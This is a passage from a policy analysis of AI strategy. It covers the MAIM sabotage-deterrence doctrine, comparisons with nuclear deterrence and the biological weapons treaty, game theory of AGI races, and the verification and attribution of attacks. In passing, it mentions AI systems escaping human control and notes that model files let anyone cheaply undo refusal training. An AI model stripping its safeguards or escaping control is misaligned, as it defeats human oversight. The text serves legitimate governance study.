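The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney go through the conditions that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
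| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
| Type of deterrence | Punishment | Mainly denial, with punishment at the top of the ladder |
| Evidence needed | Missiles in flight or explosions | Intelligence about a rival's research |
| Identity of the culprit | Essential for retaliation | Not needed to stop a project |
| What must stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
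| What each side holds | Large nuclear arsenals | No superintelligence |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two are structured differently. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually use "preemption" for a strike on an enemy that is about to attack, and "preventive war" for a strike to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. MAIM is closer to preventive war, because the rival has not attacked anyone and may not yet have a weapon.

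Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND called the threat "unilateral and coercive" in an early commentary. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Their answer is reasonable if a government faces such a bid, but it is less useful to a government that is unsure whether a rival's new data centre is for research, business or conquest.

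Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that an attack in this field may be hard to trace, but sabotage can ruin a project even if no one identifies the saboteur. In the inequality from the first section, sabotage raises d, the chance that the attempt fails, and the chance of identification appears only on the other side. The ladder does need attribution, however, because Hendrycks and Khoja want early acts of sabotage to signal growing alarm. A victim that mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, or blames the wrong country, will miss the signal.

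MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence most in that it depends on both sides being able to strike first successfully. Cold War strategists wanted both sides' weapons to be able to survive an attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", since MAD rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

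Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful. They say that MAD survived despite strains on its assumptions, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can build something more verifiable. MAIM could succeed despite being unlike MAD, but the differences mean that the long nuclear peace is no evidence that it will.

### Can states see a rival's progress?

Aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute, they accepted it only after seeing further intelligence. Skeptical officials would have more grounds to doubt evidence of an AI breakthrough.

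Timing makes the comparison even worse for MAIM. The filters detected a bomb that already existed, which was early enough for nuclear deterrence because the United States only had to discourage the Soviet Union from using it. A government relying on MAIM must act before its rival succeeds, so equally good evidence at the same stage would come too late.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can count chips and data centres fairly well, but that progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had on comparable systems. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release had surprised them. Work is also spread over many laboratories, with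 at least a dozen in the United States alone by Arnold's count. He thinks China can spy on these more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, in which case the two sides would not be equally able to deter each other.

A government might miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and that intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of real bids but misjudge 10 per cent of harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the sabotage would hit harmless projects. The agencies could demand stronger evidence before acting, but they would then miss more real bids, the same trade-off as in Schelling's warning systems.

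Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself. Frightened governments would spy and consider sabotage even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and MAIM at least encourages them to exchange information. They also say that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable state can learn a great deal. This answers the complaint that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't solve the problem. Abecassis finds the proposed solution circular because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

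Watching the laboratories may not be enough. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. They could have accurate reports of American progress and still misjudge what it would mean.

### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is a single event, whereas AI improves gradually. A state can therefore advance in steps too small to justify an attack in response, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis gives the example of automated research, where AI already helps researchers and its share of their work can grow smoothly until little is left for people to do. The same model may be good at both ordinary programming and designing its successor, so a ban on the dangerous skill would also block a lot of legitimate work.

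Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line for sabotage. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely on their own. Abecassis considers this about the latest point at which a state could react, and warns that some people expect a recursion to take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months or years.

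They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour still influence people, and the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Delaney adds that NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

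These examples show that a vague threat can restrain a government, but they show less clearly how the government would know when to stop. A pilot who crosses a border knows it, and a hacker who shuts down a power grid almost certainly knows the act is harmful. But an AI company may cross MAIM's line by making a somewhat better research assistant, which its customers and investors want. To hold back, the company would have to give up something valuable in ordinary times, at a point that nobody has specified.

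### Sabotage may only cause delay

Even a timely attack may fail to end a project, because developers save copies of their models during training and can go back to the last good one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which AI development stopped, even after missile strikes. War games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well an attack works, but real weapons programmes have also survived sabotage. Iran's nuclear programme outlasted Stuxnet, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite American cyberattacks.

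Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a related problem. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, and so does a state that continues and suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes cost about the same, it might as well try. A small inequality shows how demanding the threat then becomes. Racing pays when

(1 − s)G > sL

where G is the gain from reaching superintelligence first, s the chance that sabotage stops the attempt, and L what the state loses if it does. Suppose L is 20, mostly wasted investment. If the gain is 100, sabotage must succeed about 83 per cent of the time to deter. If the gain is 1,000, it must succeed 98 per cent of the time.

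If the gain is 1,000 and sabotage succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, L would have to be about 667. No data centre is worth that much to a state relative to the gain, so the threat would have to extend to its economy or armed forces. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without numbers. He argues that sabotage can't reliably deny success, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

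Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Sabotage would show that state that others were willing to go further, and defending against it would take money and time away from research. If the state refused all talks and fortified its projects, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider what to do next. These are real benefits, but most come after deterrence has failed.

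Delay can be more valuable than the critics allow, though, because the threat to a rival comes from the gap between the two sides. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month interruption of American projects would have closed that gap, but the gap would have remained if the United States had interrupted Chinese projects for six months too.

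### What the Iran war adds

The war with Iran in 2026 showed that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. The day after the United States and Israel began their attack, Iran sent swarms of drones against American data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports Iran's claim that it attacked again in the summer, hitting the company's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

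The attack supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states can disrupt AI infrastructure. It also supports the critics, because much of the work done in the disabled buildings could move elsewhere, and Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. Training a leading AI model is harder to move because it takes many thousands of advanced chips working together, so the same damage might delay a frontier project for longer.

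CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf as part of a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it hit small neighbouring countries without nuclear weapons during a war that had already begun. A Chinese strike on American soil in peacetime would be a much graver decision, and the Gulf attacks are weak evidence of whether any government would make it.

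They may have discouraged investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of an enormous data-centre complex in the United Arab Emirates. By September it had not signed a lease, and the deal appeared stalled. If fear of attack is the reason, this is a modest example of deterrence by denial, though a company choosing between countries gives up much less than a state that abandons superintelligence.

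### Does MAIM have a stable equilibrium?

In a Nash equilibrium, no side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual nuclear restraint is one, because a state that attacks brings destruction on itself. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM has no such equilibrium. The post gives each state three options: develop AI moderately, race for superintelligence, or attack the rival's project. Racing always looks better than moderation, it argues, because the prize for winning may be infinite while the penalty is uncertain sabotage.

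This argument depends largely on the assumption that the prize is infinite. If G is infinite in the inequality above, no chance of sabotage short of certainty is enough to deter racing. But an infinite prize would also justify a nuclear first strike with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and no government behaves as if it faced such a prize. With a finite prize, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if each side can detect a race and is able and willing to stop it often enough. And if racing were the best choice whatever the rival did, both sides racing would also be an equilibrium, though a bad one.

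The post is therefore wrong to call the concept "demonstrably false", but it identifies why MAIM is fragile. The belief that superintelligence brings total dominance makes a state willing to sabotage its rival, but it also makes the rival harder to deter. The more a rival expects to gain, the more reliable sabotage has to be.

### Hardening and dispersal

A state that fears sabotage can improve computer security, screen staff, spread training over several sites or put data centres underground. Each measure removes some of a rival's milder options on the escalation ladder. If spies can't get in and cyberattacks fail, a rival that still wants to stop the project has only missiles left. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM, in which the United States would fortify its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky,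 but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone could quickly protect AI projects from sabotage. Data centres for frontier AI cost billions of dollars, and their size and heat make them hard to bury. The supply chain for advanced chips is also fragile, and powerful states could block it for months or years. A state that tried to protect everything would fall behind in the AI race.

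They are probably right about the next few years, though less clearly about the longer term. The Emirates are considering underground data centres after the Iranian attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also judged that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This disagreement depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker might need to hit only a few sites to interrupt one training project, but would have to hit a great many to keep a country from trying again.

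MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them, as Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They add that each act of sabotage may teach the victim to block that method, until no methods are left. Companies have strong reasons to shut out thieves, and better AI will help them do it. The state with the best AI, which others would most want to stop, may therefore be the hardest to sabotage through cyberattacks.

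A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft narrows the gap by letting the thief match its rival's capability, whereas sabotage is meant to keep either state from acquiring it.

### The risk of escalation

The United States might retaliate for an attack on a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

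Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy for the opposite purpose, as proof that vague threats work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if fear of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, it should also give some protection to a national AI project. To the extent that the example supports ambiguity, it also weakens the case that states would dare to sabotage such a project.

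Their main answer is that superintelligence would cause these dangers even without MAIM, because a government that feared subjugation would still consider force. They add that a confrontation would be safer if both sides had discussed limits beforehand and escalated gradually. This is a good argument for discussing limits but a weaker one for announcing threats, because a government that has publicly promised to stop a rival may feel bound to do so, as Kennedy did over Cuba.

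Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity. Arnold describes how this might lead to war. Each government expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first.

This spiral is weaker than the nuclear one in one respect. Unlike a nuclear first strike aimed at a rival's weapons, an attack on its data centres leaves it with the missiles and hackers to retaliate in kind. The pressure to act early comes mainly from the fear that the rival will finish its project. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack, so a rival that waited for better evidence could lose its last chance to act.

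Past sabotage campaigns offer limited reassurance. Barnett and Scher list Allied operations against Germany's nuclear research in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes, but none of the targets had an arsenal like China's or Russia's to retaliate with.

### Would states behave this way?

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and either could be right without the other. Delaney estimates the chance that the forecast is right, with the United States leading in AI and China threatening sabotage. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will act forcefully enough to delay American work by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60 per cent chance that the United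 States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and small errors in them change the result. If each is 10 points too high, the result should be 15 per cent, and if each is 10 points too low, it should be 39 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that MAIM succeeds without an attack because America expects one and holds back. Even so, a careful reader of the arguments on both sides thinks MAIM is more likely to fail than to slow AI down.

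Governments don't yet appear to be acting on MAIM. In early 2026, Mazarr found that American officials assumed the United States was ahead in AI and would stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. These views could change after a sudden breakthrough, but MAIM can't restrain states that don't expect one.

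### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr would reverse the policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, they would protect their data centres, power grids and other essential systems, so that neither could disarm the other with a surprise attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Its strategy doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it.

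Both proposals draw on the protection of forces, the part of nuclear strategy that MAIM leaves out. They also include a limited kind of matching, in which a state would keep up well enough to defend itself without trying to deny its rival the same ability.

Mazarr's version depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances in different fields, so that neither side would gain total power at a single moment and both would have time to adapt. If recursive self-improvement instead produced an overwhelming lead within months, strong defences and a promise not to attack might leave the slower state helpless. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily fortified race would invite panic.

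Mazarr would disperse and fortify the data centres that companies are building now, while MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable. A government that fortified its own projects while threatening its rival's would weaken both approaches, because the rival would have reason to doubt any promise of restraint and less ability to enforce it.

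## The case for mutual restraint

Rivals could agree not to build the weapon, rather than continue the race while threatening to sabotage AI projects or fortifying them. If the agreement holds, neither has to fear an attack, pay for a way to respond to one, or guess in a crisis what the other is about to do. They also run less risk of accidents, theft and imitation by other countries, which deterrence does little to prevent. The main precedent is the BWC, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons.

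### What the biological weapons treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member countries, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or hold weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons.

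The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may study a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine or test a mask, but the same work breaks the treaty if the aim is a weapon. This wording covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972, so the treaty doesn't go out of date. But the wording also makes violations hard to prove, because an inspector would have to judge what the work was for.

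The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspections during the Cold War, and Western governments accepted a ban without inspections partly because they had little use for biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Members began negotiating a binding verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies.

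### The negotiations in late 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group brought verification back into formal discussion for the first time in 20 years, according to *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Its mandate, as given in a United Nations (2026) transcript, includes "possible legally-binding measures".

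Progress has been slow. The group had hoped to adopt its final report in December 2025 but ran out of time, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This agreement is provisional and binds nobody unless members accept the whole report. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the treaty's 2027 review conference could act on the report.

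Even complete success would not create an inspectorate, because the draft proposes only another working group, open to all members, to discuss verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates disagreed in August over whether any arrangements the group considered could be legally binding, and that the United States questioned the phrase "legally binding". Iran and Russia had raised objections in several recent sessions. Trade is another obstacle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports.

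Failure could set the treaty back years. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol the obvious choice.

### Why the ban has held without retaliation in kind

CBW Events calls the treaty an underlying success, because biological weapons have not spread as widely over the past half-century as many people feared. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty, since most states might have avoided the weapons anyway.

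The two explanations support each other. States find it hardest to give up a weapon that they need most when a rival has it. Biological weapons are easier for most states to give up, because retaliating with them would come late, and vaccines, masks and conventional forces are more useful against a rival that has them. Widespread condemnation means that any government that wants a programme must keep it secret, and a secret arsenal can't deter anyone. The ban therefore removes much of the defensive reason for having biological weapons, and leaves a state that cheats with a weapon useful mainly for attack.

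Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme has a military value of 10 and costs 5 to run, and that its discovery would bring a loss of 100 through sanctions and damaged alliances. Even a 10 per cent chance of discovery would make the programme not worth running, because 10 − 5 − 10 = −5. If biotechnology raised the military value to 50, the programme would be worth 35 at the same chance of discovery, and that chance would have to exceed 45 per cent to deter the state. A ban can therefore survive weak verification while the weapon has little military value, but it needs much better verification if that value rises.

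Biotechnology could have this effect if it made the results of an attack more predictable or let attackers protect their own people more reliably. Either change would weaken objections that American officials raised in 1969. The working group's chair opened the August session by citing reports of scientists using AI to design viruses not seen in nature, and Guterres warned in December that technology was making such weapons more accessible. These are good reasons to worry about terrorists and weak states, but weaker evidence that a major power would find biological weapons worth the risk, since infections still take time to develop and a victim's nuclear forces would still work.

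### The argument against racing to AGI

Superintelligence would be useful to any state that controlled it, so AI lacks the feature that has made the biological ban easiest to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is against every state's interest, including the likely winner's. By racing they mean making it the main aim of AI policy to get there first. They find four assumptions behind the case for doing so:

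1. AGI is possible soon.
2. A state that controls it while its rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing or is likely to.

On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in three steps until the race becomes a different game. The table gives their numbers for what one state receives in each outcome, though they stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

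| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the dangers doesn't change the decision by itself. Racing still beats holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. The decision would change if a race were worse than domination by the rival, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention as a possibility because a race might end in human extinction. Otherwise, their case for restraint depends on the smaller prize and the benefits of cooperation.

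With the final payoffs, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate too. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in three. If racing alone were worth 4.5 instead of 3, that threshold would rise to two in three. So even after all the changes, the argument is sensitive to how much a state gains by racing alone.

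Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes: AI systems that escape human control, misuse by whoever commands them, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical research into making AI do what its makers intend deals directly with only the first. Racing also leaves less time for that research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And a test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

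Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but point out that better models can't shorten the time needed for laws, treaties and public debate.

A state with much better AI might dominate its rivals, but one only slightly ahead might not. Rivals can also catch up by stealing models. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, people generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would keep out the best-equipped states. They add that if AI began improving itself quickly enough to create a huge lead, the leading state would also be more likely to lose control of it.

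None of this rules out a decisive lead, as the paper acknowledges. But its argument could go further. If winning doesn't let a state dominate the others, losing is also less terrible, so holding back while a rival races should be worth more than 0. If it were worth more than 1, the payoff when both race, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

**The rival's intentions.** In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their models. They also cited research that found no good public evidence that China was racing, and feared that an American race could persuade it to start. Since then the Pentagon has described military AI as a race and made dominance its goal. Its policy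 concerns the military use of AI more than AGI, but it makes American restraint harder for Beijing to believe.

**Cooperation.** The last change to the table, from 3 to 5, depends on states being able to check one another's behaviour and punish violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They do not estimate how likely an agreement is. Their argument gives both sides a good reason to want restraint, but each side still needs a reason to believe that the other will show it.

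### How a leading state could make restraint believable

Belief is hardest to establish when one state is far ahead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Their model has two states and three stages:

1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal, such as a public promise or a payment.
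2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

This example uses invented numbers to show which signals work. Suppose peace is worth 0 to both sides and each would lose 100 in a war. If an aggressive leader exploited its advantage, it would gain 500 and the rival would lose 800. A restrained leader would gain nothing from exploiting the advantage.

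Spending money at the start does not reassure the rival. A restrained leader would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 600 because it would also collect its 500 later. Any payment too large for an aggressive leader would therefore be too large for a restrained one. Ongoing costs fail for the same reason if the leader has to pay them whatever it does.

A signal can work if it makes exploitation unprofitable. If a leader would lose at least 500 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive leader would keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. This standard is demanding because the penalty has to match everything an aggressive state could hope to gain.

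The threat of a damaged reputation is unlikely to be enough to make a country keep its promises. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, or that a dominant country would care much about foreign disapproval. A deposit might work better. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and a deposit that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

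Another approach is to remove the option of exploitation, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. A system that did refuse might still help build a successor without the restriction, or invent something with peaceful uses that the armed forces could turn into a weapon.

A restrained president may also lose an election or grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the model, the rival stays at peace only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from exploitation. With the numbers above, that limit is 100/800, or 12.5 per cent.

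Because of the same threshold, modest measures could still matter. A real rival would not be certain that a decisive advantage was possible or that the United States would get one. Suppose it thinks each of these is 50 per cent likely, and sees a 60 per cent chance that Washington would exploit the advantage. The combined risk is 15 per cent, enough to justify war in the model. If steady diplomacy, cautious appointments and stronger congressional oversight of covert action lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of exploitation to 40 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 10 per cent and the rival would wait.

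Less reassurance may be necessary than the model implies, because it assumes that a preventive war would end the threat. If an attack would only delay the leader, as critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect, the rival has less to gain from attacking. The measures could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI-derived weapons might convince other governments that such weapons were coming.

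### What each side could verify

A state can rely less on promises if it can see what its rival is doing, but how much it can see varies greatly by type of weapon.

| Subject of an agreement | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and warheads | Silos, submarines and bombers | Warheads in storage |
| Biological laboratories | Buildings and equipment, if inspectors can enter | The purpose of the work |
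| AI hardware | Large data centres | Hidden or scattered chips, and what they are running |
| AI software | The behaviour of a system that its owner allows others to test | Secret systems, and later changes to tested ones |

Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers because the warheads they carried were hard to count. An AI treaty could similarly limit chips, since leading AI projects need large clusters of them, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider relatively easy to monitor. But better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. If a dangerous system needed eight times as many chips as the treaty allowed, and the number needed halved every year, a fixed limit would stop working after three years.

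AI software is more like biology, because the same system can serve peaceful and military purposes. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to be sure that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Testing can help with the known systems, but anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking much of a country's computing hardware, a level of intrusion that neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted. Chips with built-in limits on their use might help, but could take several years to develop.

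### Two diplomatic steps in November 2026

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Compliance would be hard to verify whether or not the rules are binding, because a drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one that waits for human approval, and a software update could turn one into the other.

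Nine days later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. These aims fall well short of an agreement to forgo superintelligence, and a country could meet them while racing to build it. Independent checks would still be useful if they gave governments experience of inspecting one another's AI, because any stricter agreement would require such inspections.

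### Does restraint reward cheating?

A defender of matching can reply that restraint without verification rewards cheating, because a state that honours the treaty gives up a weapon that a cheating adversary still has. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that this can happen.

How much cheating on a ban matters depends on what the cheating state can do with its advantage. Soviet biological weapons did not let Moscow dominate the United States, which still had its nuclear forces. A state can tolerate some cheating if it has other ways to withstand the weapon, and better defences also reduce what the cheating state can gain.

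The objection is much stronger for AI, because a state that cheated successfully might gain an advantage that no other weapon could offset. If that is true, an unverified promise to stop AI development would be reckless. But matching a rival's capabilities has a similar weakness, because the rival could also pull ahead in secret during a race.

A workable agreement would therefore begin with what inspectors can check, such as large data centres, and let each side keep the staff and chips it would need to resume work if the other cheated. If the honest state needed six months to discover a violation and three more to restart, the cheat would gain nine months. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months in 2025, so a nine-month gap might be tolerable if progress stayed steady. But if each generation of AI greatly sped up work on the next, nine months could be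 decisive. The two sides would then have to detect cheating much faster, or stop well before AI reached that point.

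## Whether the attacker can be identified and punished

The victim of an attack with a pathogen or hostile code may not know who attacked it, or even that it was attacked, whereas a country that suspects a rival of breaking a treaty already knows which rival to watch. The victim must establish both facts before it can punish the attacker, whether it retaliates with nuclear weapons, conventional weapons or an attack in kind.

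### Missiles, outbreaks and denial

In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy secretary of defense, said that a missile "comes with a return address" and that a computer virus generally does not. Satellites and radar can track a ballistic missile from its launch, so the victim knows within minutes where it came from. Few states own such missiles, and a government can hardly deny a launch that several other governments have tracked.

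An outbreak does not immediately show that an attack has occurred or who carried it out. Infected people feel well during the incubation period, which may last days or weeks, and the first doctors they see have little reason to suspect anything but ordinary illness. Health officials have to notice a pattern and determine whether the outbreak is natural before they look for a culprit, who has had all that time to prepare a denial. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological agents covertly.

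According to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), investigators need early samples, a clear account of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material to compare with the organism. Agencies compete for the samples because the police want to preserve them as evidence, while health officials want to share them so that others can develop treatments.

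Past investigations have taken years. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and outside scientists needed well over a decade to establish that the cause was an accident. The FBI took seven years to attribute the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at Fort Detrick. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after more than six years. The United Nations has had a procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks since 1987, but has never used it for a biological one.

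None of these cases was an attack by one state on another, so they may make identifying the attacker look harder than it would be in a war. If soldiers at several airbases fell ill just before an invasion, the victim would hardly need laboratory evidence to know whom to suspect. Brodie's argument that attacks grow out of open hostility still holds in that situation, but it is much weaker for an outbreak in peacetime, when a country may have several enemies and the most likely explanation is that nobody attacked.

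### Cyberattacks and AI agents

Hackers can route an attack through other people's computers and imitate other hackers' methods. MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* describes how Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt television and internet systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Two years earlier, Russian agencies had broken into the servers of the Democratic National Committee in Washington and posed as a lone Romanian hacker.

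American officials eventually blamed Russia for both, so attributing a cyberattack is possible. But a government has to decide how to respond while the evidence is still unclear, and it may decide to do nothing. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks, in a breach investigators named Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Washington did not retaliate because the culprits might have been Chinese civilians or another country imitating China.

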